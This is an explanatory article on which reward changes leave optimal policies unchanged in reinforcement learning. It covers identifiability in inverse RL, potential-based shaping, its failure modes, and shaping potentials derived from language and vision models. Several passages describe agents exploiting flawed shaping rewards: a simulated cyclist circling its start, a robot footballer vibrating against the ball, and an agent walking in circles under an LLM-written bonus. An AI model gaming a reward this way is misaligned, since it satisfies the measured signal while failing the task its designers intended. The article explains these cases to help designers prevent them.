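# Which reward changes leave optimal policies unchanged, and what a learned reward leaves undetermined

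## Rewards, policies and why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that searches for behaviour with the highest total reward over time. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as an easy case: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. For a robot that should clean a table, nobody knows exactly what reward to write down. So engineers adjust a reward by hand until training works, or they fit one to data, such as recordings of an expert or people's judgements about which of two attempts went better. Either way, the reward they optimise differs from the one they had in mind, and they need to know whether the difference matters.

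Changing a reward function often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because many different reward functions make the same behaviour best. This helps when altering a reward to speed up training, but it makes it harder to infer a reward from behaviour, since even unlimited data can leave a large set of candidates.

### An environment with two buttons

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and dynamics $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each step and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 two steps from now counts for 0.81. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

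A small example MDP has three states, Start, A and B. The agent begins at Start, where it can press Left, which always leads to A, or Right, which always leads to B. A and B each have a single action, which leads back to the same state, so the agent stays there forever. Pressing Left gives a reward of 0 and pressing Right gives 2. Every step in A gives 1 and every step in B gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

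The return of a run through an environment is its discounted total reward,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. Write $\bar R(s,a)$ for the immediate reward that action $a$ brings on average in state $s$. The Bellman equation then ties the two together:

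$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. State A has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Left gives no immediate reward and leads to A, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. State B has value 0, so the value of Right is just its immediate reward, 2. Left is therefore better, even though Right gives a larger immediate reward.

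Averaging $V^\pi$ over the starting states gives the policy's expected return $J(\pi)$. A policy that presses Left with probability $p$ has $J = 9p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 7p$.

An action is optimal in a state if it maximises

$$Q^\star(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^\star(s',a'),$$

and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions, in every state. This asks for slightly more than the highest $J$. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a policy can earn the maximum and still blunder in states that it never visits. In the two-button example the only optimal policy always presses Left.

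Regret measures what a bad choice costs:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi') - J(\pi),$$

where $J$ uses the true reward and $\Pi$ is the policy class, the set of policies among which the optimiser can choose. Always pressing Right has a regret of 9 − 2 = 7. That number depends on the units of the reward, so Skalse and Abate scale regret by the gap between the best and the worst policy. The gap is also 7 here, which gives always-Right a scaled regret of 1, the worst possible.

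Real demonstrators do not press the best button every time, and much of the literature works with a softer notion. The soft-optimal policy, or maximum causal entropy policy, maximises return plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right].$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is 0 when the policy always takes the same action and highest when it picks uniformly at random. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The solution takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)$, where

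$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\text{soft}}(s'), \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

The logarithm of the sum smoothly approximates the maximum in $Q^\star$. A and B have one action each, so the choice there can't be random, and the soft values at Start are again 9 and 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent presses Left with probability $e^9/(e^9+e^2)$, about 0.999. With $\alpha = 7$, the probability drops to about 0.73.

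Economists derive the same formula from models in which the agent does not randomise but reacts to private circumstances that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that if these hidden shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a standard skewed bell curve) with the matching scale, both accounts yield the same policy. No record of states and actions can then show whether the agent's choices vary because it randomises or because its hidden circumstances change.

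### A second reward

Now suppose the reward is 9 for Left, 2 for Right and 0 in A and B. The table compares it with the true reward and with a reward that is zero everywhere.

| | True reward | Second reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing Left | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Pressing Right | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each step in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each step in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of Left | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Value of Right | 2 | 2 | 0 |

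Each button has the same value under the true reward as under the second reward, and the agent has no choice to make in A or B. So the two rewards have the same optimal policy, and the same soft-optimal policy for every $\alpha$. However long an observer watches the agent, they can't learn from its behaviour whether it presses Left for the button itself or for what comes after.

A little algebra shows where the slack comes from. Write $r_L$, $r_R$, $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the four payments. Behaviour at Start depends on them only through the difference

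$$(r_L + 9r_A) - (r_R + 9r_B),$$

which is 7 under both rewards. Four unknowns hide behind one number. An observer who knows $\alpha$ and sees a soft-optimal agent can recover the 7 from the odds of Left against Right. An observer who sees an optimal agent always press Left learns only that the difference is not negative. The two rewards do come apart once the buttons lead elsewhere or the discount factor changes.

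### Where the question came from

Utility theory already had a mild version of the problem. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences over gambles determine this function up to a positive affine transformation. This means the function's zero and unit are arbitrary, since multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant are the only changes that always preserve the preferences.

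The same two operations are harmless for rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove for rewards attached to states that they leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with those states. In the two-button example, adding 1 to every payment makes Left worth 19 and Right worth 12, and the gap is still 7. (This needs a process that runs forever. Where an episode can end early, a constant bonus per step pays the agent for dragging it out.)

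Sequential choice allows much more freedom than that. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding discounted differences of any function of the state to the reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator pursues that reward. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objective a given control law optimises. Ng and Russell posed it for MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations.

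Their theorem shows why the zero reward always gets through. For a reward vector $R$ with one entry per state, a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ is the matrix under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the list of state values, so the condition means that no other action leads, on average, to states with higher values than the policy's action does. When $R = 0$, every inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$, so the condition holds. In the two-button example, where pressing a button also gives a reward, the corresponding condition for Left is $r_L + 9r_A \ge r_R + 9r_B$, which also holds when all the rewards are zero.

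To choose among the rewards that fit an observed policy, Ng and Russell used heuristics that pick the one under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. The heuristics return a single reward, but the data are equally consistent with the others.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the zero-reward example has led people to think rewards cannot be identified in any MDP model, even though constant rewards cannot explain every behaviour under maximum-entropy models. In the two-button example, a soft-optimal agent with zero reward would press each button half the time, so a long run of Lefts rules out the zero reward but not the second reward.

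Conversely, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, every policy is optimal under some reward. Assuming only that an agent optimises some reward therefore rules out no behaviour.

Amin and Singh sort these causes by whether an experiment can remove them. They call the ambiguity from constant rewards and changes of unit representational unidentifiability, which no experiment can remove. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two substantively different rewards fit the same behaviour in the observed environment. The true reward and the second reward are an example, and observing behaviour in a well-chosen different environment would distinguish them.

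### What a change of reward should preserve

Whether two rewards count as "the same" depends on how they will be used. If an optimiser will find the best policy and deploy it, a change of reward only has to preserve the set of optimal policies. But training often stops short of the best policy. The ranking of suboptimal policies then matters too, so the change has to preserve the whole policy order, which is the ranking of all policies by $J$. Someone who trains with an entropy bonus, or wants to predict a fallible demonstrator, needs the change to preserve the soft-optimal policy, which depends on how much better one option is than another as well as on which is better.

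Halving the second reward preserves the ranking of policies but changes the soft-optimal policy. The reward is now 4.5 for Left and 1 for Right, so $J = 1 + 3.5p$, which still increases with $p$. With $\alpha = 1$, the soft-optimal agent now presses Right about once in 34 tries, up from about once in 1,100.

Two rewards with the same optimal policy can rank the other policies differently only if there is a third button. Suppose Left is worth 9 and Right is worth 2 under both rewards, while Middle is worth 5 under the first and 1 under the second. Left is the only optimal action under both. But always pressing Middle beats always pressing Right under the first reward and loses to it under the second, so an optimiser that cannot reach Left would press Middle under the first and Right under the second.

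Skalse and Abate prove that, for a fixed environment and a known $\alpha$, the soft-optimal policy determines the policy order, and the policy order determines the optimal policies. Neither converse holds in general. The exceptions are very small environments, such as the original two-button example, which has one decision and two options. There, knowing that Left is strictly better determines the policy order.

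The order of policies is informative partly because rewards cannot produce every ranking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an example of an environment with four policies, where reward functions can represent only six of the twelve strict rankings that remain after removing a symmetry.

### When the data are good enough

A reward is partially identifiable when even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the rewards in that set as equally plausible given the feedback. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) found a way to determine whether this ambiguity does any harm.

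They treat a data source as a function $f$ from the true reward $R^*$ to whatever an observer would see with unlimited data, for instance the demonstrator's policy. A learner that fits the data perfectly ends up with some reward $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$, and the data give it no reason to prefer one such $R'$ to another. So $f$ sorts all possible rewards into groups whose members it cannot separate. They treat a use of the reward in the same way, as a function $g$ from a reward to the thing someone wants to compute, such as the set of optimal policies. This sorts rewards into groups that the user can treat alike. The data suffice for the use when

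$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

In other words, the grouping by data must be at least as fine as the grouping by use.

Suppose the data are the button presses of a soft-optimal agent with $\alpha = 1$. The data can't distinguish between the infinitely many rewards that give Left 7 more than Right, so these form one group. This ambiguity doesn't matter for picking the best button in the same environment, because every reward in the group favours Left. But the data can't determine the value of state A, which is 10 under the true reward and 0 under the second.

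Now suppose the data come from an agent that always takes an optimal action but may break ties in any way, and that it always presses Left. The zero reward fits this data because it makes every action optimal, so someone who optimises it may press Right, at a regret of 7. Observing optimal behaviour is therefore not always enough to reproduce it. Skalse and Abate show that it is enough if the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability, since an action that never appears must then be suboptimal.

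If two rewards can't be distinguished using some object, they also can't be distinguished using anything computed from that object alone. The true reward and the second reward share all their action-values at Start, so no data source that depends only on those values can separate them.

The test assumes unlimited data and a demonstrator who behaves as the model supposes. Skalse and colleagues concede that people rarely behave that way. Under those assumptions, whether a reward is good enough depends on what it will be used for. Rawat and Rust describe a demanding use. Economists fitted a model of the Danish car market to behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used it to work out what lower taxes would do. A reward that only reproduced what Danes did under the old tax could have led to wrong predictions about lower taxes.

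## Adding a shaping reward without changing the best policy

The simplest reason to change a reward is to speed up training in the environment where the agent will work. Many tasks give a reward only on success, so an agent that explores at random may make thousands of attempts without receiving any. Its learning algorithm then has no basis for ranking the attempts. A shaping reward is a reward for intermediate progress that the designer adds to the task's own reward. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described guiding animals to complex behaviour through simpler steps.

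Shaping can easily change the task by accident. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to teach a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer that receives a bonus for getting the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball to touch it repeatedly and never tries to score.

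For example, suppose an agent moves along a row of states, with a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal at the end. The designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can repeat this until it has collected more than the goal's 100. The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 for every step back. A round trip then gives −2, the same as before the designer changed the reward.

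### Paying for changes in potential

The result of Ng, Harada and Russell turns this cure into a general procedure:

1. Choose a potential $\Phi(s)$ for each state, a number that estimates how promising the state is.
2. If episodes can end, set the potential to 0 in whatever state an episode ends.
3. On every step from $s$ to $s'$, add the shaping term
$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$
where $\gamma$ is the task's own discount factor and also the one the learning algorithm uses.

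Any bounded potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but a good one approximates the optimal value of each state. For a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. For a task where the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, they multiplied an estimate of the steps to the finish by the share of subgoals still ahead.

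There are two short proofs that the procedure works. One adds up the shaping terms along a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the run never ends, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to 0 as $N$ grows, because $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, the term is 0. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the agent does not choose its starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves the order of the policies and each policy's regret unchanged.

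The other proof works state by state, so it also covers states that a good policy never visits. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for the optimal action-values and regroup:

$$Q^\star(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^\star(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with $Q^\star(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ as the action-value. Since that equation has only one solution, shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. This amount doesn't depend on the action, so the best action in each state is unchanged.

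The action-values of any fixed policy shift in the same way. *Reward Shaping* concludes that a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of optimal. The soft-optimal policy is also unchanged, because it depends only on differences between action-values in the same state. The notes also credit Evan Porteus with a similar theorem in 1975, well before researchers used it in reinforcement learning.

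If state A in the two-button example has potential 10 and Start and B have potential 0, shaping adds $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ to the reward for pressing Left and $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ to the reward for each step in A. The other rewards stay the same, so the result is the second reward from the previous section. The penalties for staying in A gradually cancel the bonus for reaching it.

### Why no other bonus is always safe

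Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If no potential $\Phi$ yields the shaping term $F$, then there exist dynamics and a reward function $R$ for which no policy that is optimal under $R+F$ is optimal under $R$. The course notes *Inverse RL* state that this holds for some dynamics and some reward, not all, and that more changes may be harmless once the dynamics and the original reward are fixed.

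The proof is easy to sketch using a definition from *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), which calls a reward conservative if any two endless runs from the same state earn the same total, and proves that the conservative rewards are exactly the differences of bounded potentials. So if $F$ lacks the potential form, two runs from some state must collect amounts of shaping reward that differ by some $\delta > 0$. In an environment where the agent chooses between those two runs, the original reward can give $\delta/2$ to the run that collects less shaping reward and nothing to the other. The run with less shaping reward is then better by $\delta/2$ under the original reward, but worse by $\delta/2$ once $F$ is added.

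For example, suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 only for pressing Right. No potential produces this bonus. The original reward favours Left by 7, so with the bonus Right is worth 5 against Left's 9, and the agent still presses Left. Any bonus below 7 would also leave the best action unchanged. If the original reward favoured Left by only 1.5, the bonus would make Right better by 1.5. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a particular bonus changes the best policy in a particular environment. But to know that the bonus is harmless, the designer must know how far apart the actions' values are, and someone who knows that has mostly solved the task already.

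The original proof lets the dynamics vary freely, but Jenner and colleagues show that partial knowledge of the environment often doesn't make other bonuses safe. Suppose the designer knows only that certain transitions are impossible, and suppose that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions can lead to them. Then potential shaping is the only addition that preserves the optimal policies for all the remaining dynamics and all rewards. The two-button example meets this condition, so even with its dynamics completely fixed, an addition that is safe for every reward must be a potential difference. More changes are safe when the outcome of an action is random and its probabilities are known, and Skalse and colleagues characterise the full set of safe changes for each task.

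### Where the guarantee breaks

In practice, most failures of potential shaping occur because the sum of the shaping rewards does not cancel completely. The second reward is a convenient example because it is zero at A and B, so an episode can end there without changing the value of either button.

Suppose the designer misjudges the task and gives B a potential of 10 and A a potential of 0. If the process runs forever, the error doesn't change the value of Right. Pressing Right earns an extra 9, but each later step in B loses 1, which is worth −9 in total, so Right is still worth 2. If the episode instead ends on reaching B, the agent keeps the extra 9 because those later losses never occur. Right is then worth 11, more than Left.

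Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, identified the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ as the cause. In his example, one goal has reward 0 and potential 1000, while another has reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, entering them gives $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the goal with reward 0 whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. He had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the last step, but this creates the same problem with the potentials of the states just before the goals. Setting the terminal potential to 0 solves it, because the shaping reward on the last step then subtracts the potential the agent had built up.

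This applies to time limits too. If a run ends in a state because time ran out, that state needs potential 0 for that run, although it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. An error here matters more when the discount factor is closer to 1. A leftover potential of 10 after 50 steps adds about 0.05 to the discounted return when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 6 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent trained with this error typically ends its episodes in promising-looking states without completing the task.

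Adding a constant to every step's reward is a special case of potential shaping. A bonus of $k$ per step is the shaping term for a potential of $-k/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, which is −10 for $k=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. This is why the constant in the previous section didn't change the best policy in an endless task, where it raised every action's value by 10. But when episodes can end, a potential of −10 everywhere breaks the rule about terminal states.

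Take the second reward again and let the episode end on reaching A, while B still goes on forever. With a bonus of 1 per step, Left is worth 9 + 1 = 10 and Right is worth 2 + 10 = 12. The agent presses Right and sits in B collecting the bonus. Now let the episode end on reaching B instead, with A going on forever, and charge 1 per step. Left is worth 9 − 10 = −1 and Right is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent takes the quick way out. Episodes that grow longer after someone adds a bonus, or shorter after someone adds a step cost, are a sign of this problem. (If the designer really does care about speed, the step cost belongs in the true reward and shaping has nothing to do with it.)

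A mismatched discount factor causes a subtler leak. Parr notes that people sometimes leave the discount out of the shaping term altogether. Suppose the term uses $g$ in place of the task's $\gamma$. In an endless run the shaping payments then add up to

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (g-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

If $g$ is larger than $\gamma$, the agent in effect earns a small extra reward for every step it spends in a state with positive potential, so it stays there. If $g$ is smaller than $\gamma$, it avoids such states. With $g=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a potential of 10 at B, pressing Right earns an extra 10 and staying in B brings no penalty, so Right is worth 12 and the agent chooses it. Changing the task's discount after the reward has been shaped also creates a mismatch between $g$ and $\gamma$.

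Summing the discounted shaping rewards over a finished episode reveals all of these errors. The sum should always be exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$, and if it isn't, some part of the shaping depends on what the agent does. Logging the unshaped return during training also helps, because an agent that exploits a faulty shaping term will improve its shaped return while its unshaped return stalls or drops.

### Potentials that change during training

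Designers often want to improve the potential as they learn more about the task, and for years the proofs covered only fixed potentials. Some researchers believed that the potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. Let the potential depend on the time as well as the state, and use

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

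where $t$ is the moment the agent arrived in $s$ and $t'$ the moment it arrived in $s'$. The potential that the agent gains on arrival is then the same number that it gives up on leaving. The sum cancels as before, and every action-value in a state falls by that state's current potential. The potential never has to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with random potentials that never settled.

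An easy mistake is to look up both potentials in the newest version of the function, which can change the best policy. Suppose the potential of A rises by 1 at every time step and the other two potentials stay at 0. For each step the agent spends in A, the shaping reward adds A's old potential and then subtracts its new one, which is higher by 1. The discounted losses add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Left is worth 9 under the true reward, so these losses reduce its value to 0 and the agent switches to Right. With the stored potentials, it would have kept choosing Left.

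A potential that changes over time leaves the best policy unchanged if the program stores the value it used when the agent entered a state, reuses that value when the agent leaves, and applies the learner's own discount factor. The potential must still be 0 when an episode ends.

### Why learning speeds up or slows down

If shaping leaves the optimal policy alone, it may seem odd that it helps at all. The explanation lies in how a learner estimates values. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated action-values and corrects one entry after each step:

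$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\big[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward it just received and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Suppose a learner's estimates all start at zero, its learning rate is 1, and an experimenter puts it back at Start from time to time. Under the true reward, its first press of Left gives an estimate of 0 and its first press of Right gives an estimate of 2, so Right seems better. Steps in A raise the estimate there to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. Another press of Left gives an estimate above 2 only after the third of these steps. With the potential of 10 at A, the first press of Left gives the correct estimate of 9.

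A learner without shaping would do just as well if its table started with 10 for A. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this is no coincidence. Compare a learner that receives potential shaping with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. As long as the two tables differ by exactly $\Phi$, the bracket in the update formula comes out the same for both:

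$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the difference is still $\Phi$ after the update. If the learners choose actions by comparing values within a state, as the usual methods do, they will choose each action with the same probability after the same experience. A potential is in effect a first guess about the values, which enough experience corrects.

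If the potential equals the optimal value in every state, the shaped optimal values are all 0. Parr points out that value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, then finishes in a single pass. In the two-button example, Start must also get the potential 9. Left then gives a reward of 0 and Right gives −7, so comparing the immediate rewards is enough to find the best button.

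Wiewiora warns that when the initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal, whereas optimistic values keep that time polynomial if the environment is deterministic. For small problems, he recommends setting the initial table directly instead of shaping. Shaping is still of interest where no table exists, for example with continuous states. Devlin and Kudenko show that initial values also can't replace shaping when the potential changes over time, because a table set at the start can't reflect later changes.

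The guarantee concerns what the learner will eventually find, so it helps little if training has to stop early. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it can change which one the learner has reached by then. With several agents, the effect can be permanent. Devlin and Kudenko explain that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no single agent gains by deviating, but may lead the agents to a different equilibrium than they would have reached without it.

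### Potentials from language and vision models

Writing a good potential takes knowledge of the task, and researchers have begun to get that knowledge from pretrained models. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a vision-language model, which reads images and text and answers in text. They show it two images of a simulated robot arm together with a sentence describing the goal, and ask which image is closer to it. From the answers they train a network that assigns each image a score $r(s)$. The potential is

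$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma(r(s)),$$

with 0 in terminal states, where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal's reward of 1, so that stepping into a terminal goal state still pays. Whenever the network changes, they recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience, which ensures that both halves of each difference come from the same version.

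The models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and their labels were often poor. Across seven tasks with 10,000 image pairs each, accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 75.3%, while always choosing the image in the same position would have scored 49.5%. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders.

Even so, in the five tasks where the labels were better than chance, shaping sped up learning compared with the success reward alone. For comparison, Müller and Kudenko also trained agents with an earlier method that adds a model-based score directly to the reward, without taking differences. That method helped in two of the five tasks and made it harder for agents to learn good policies in the other three. In the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, shaping helped slightly, and the agents did no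 worse than those trained on the success reward alone.

A further experiment replaced the model with an artificial labeller of adjustable accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, the agents learned to open the door after a slow start. They ended up doing better than the agents without shaping, perhaps because any encouragement to explore helps when success is rare. This is good evidence that the theorem's guarantee holds in practice with neural networks and noisy labels, although most comparisons rest on five training runs each. The guarantee covers only errors in the potential, so if the task's own reward is wrong, shaping will leave the wrong policy optimal.

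In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model split a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one, then use that score as the potential. They checked the idea on a three-state MDP with four potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the base reward, and the best policy stayed the same each time. They did not test learning speed. They turned shaping off in their reinforcement learning trial because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware.

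The paper's construction also has a gap. On a step that starts under subgoal $g$, the shaping term is $\gamma\Phi(s',g)-\Phi(s,g)$. If the agent completes $g$ on that step, the next step subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$, the potential for the new subgoal $g'$, so the two potentials at $s'$ no longer cancel. If the potential is 1 for the finished subgoal and 0 for the next, the agent keeps the difference as a bonus. The proposition covers any rule for switching subgoals, but the formula supports it only while the subgoal stays the same. Using the new subgoal in the first term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g')-\Phi(s,g)$, would fix this.

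Hounwanou and colleagues' numbers also include a terminal potential. A constant potential of 1 should lower the optimal value by 1, from 0.9 to −0.1, but they report 0.71. The extra 0.81 is $0.9^2 \times 1$, the discounted potential left over when the episode ends after two steps. This leftover term happened not to change the best policy in this small example.

Many systems have a language model write the reward code directly instead of using potentials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied such rewards in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, as the bicycle had, and solved the task about 5% of the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, receiving 0.02 at every step forever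 adds up to a discounted total of 2, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal.

Rewards without the potential form can greatly increase an agent's success rate, but they can also lower it. On DoorKey-8×8, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping, 58.3% with a reward from a single request to the model, 97.6% when the model could revise its reward up to three times after short training runs, and 100% with bonuses written by people. On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, the single-request rewards cut success from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revision raised it only to 54.4%. When Wang and colleagues gave the single-request condition equally detailed instructions, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revising.

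Some of these bonuses are easy to convert into potentials. A bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key becomes a potential of 0.2 in every non-terminal state where the agent holds the key, so the agent loses about as much reward by dropping the key as it gained by picking it up. A bonus for each forward step has no equivalent potential, because it rewards the movement wherever it leads.

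## Testing whether two rewards are equivalent in one environment

Potential shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics, so a designer can use it without knowing the dynamics. A designer who knows the dynamics can change a reward in several other ways that also preserve its optimal policies. This matters most when both rewards already exist, such as an original and an engineer's rewrite of it, or the learned rewards from two training runs. The two may be equivalent in the environment where the agent will work even if no potential turns one into the other.

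### Other changes that preserve the best policy

As halving the second reward showed, multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the policy order but changes the soft-optimal policy. The entropy bonus doesn't scale with the rewards, so anyone who trains with it has to multiply its weight $\alpha$ by the same number to keep the soft-optimal policy unchanged.

Skalse and colleagues point out that other ways of rescaling can change the best policy, even if they preserve the ranking of single rewards and keep zero at zero. Raising every reward in the two-button example to the fourth power leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but turns 2 into 16. Left is still worth 9, but Right is now worth 16, so the best choice switches from Left to Right.

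Successor-state redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average:

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R_2(s,a,s') - R_1(s,a,s')\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

Suppose the Left button jams one time in ten and sends the agent to B. A designer could give a reward of 1 whenever Left leads to A and −9 whenever it leads to B. The average reward for pressing Left is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, the same as before. The agent can't choose which outcome occurs, so its decision depends only on the average.

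Redistribution also permits any change to the reward for an outcome with probability 0. In the original two-button example, Left never leads to B, so a reward function could assign that outcome a million and no policy would receive it. Learned rewards often include such values, because a neural network returns a number for every input, including transitions that never happen.

If a reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute across next states. Shaping still applies if its term is averaged over next states. It then adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s)$, so the reward still depends only on the state and the action.

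If no policy can reach a state from any starting state, any change to that state's rewards leaves every policy's expected return and the best actions in reachable states the same. Such a change can still alter which action is best in the unreachable state itself. Since an optimal policy must take optimal actions in every state, this strictly counts as a change to the optimal policies, but it only matters if the starting states or the dynamics change.

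The optimality-preserving transformations form the largest set, because they keep the optimal actions and nothing else. $R_2$ is such a transformation of $R_1$ if there is a function $\psi$ that assigns a number to each state and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\big] \le \psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$.

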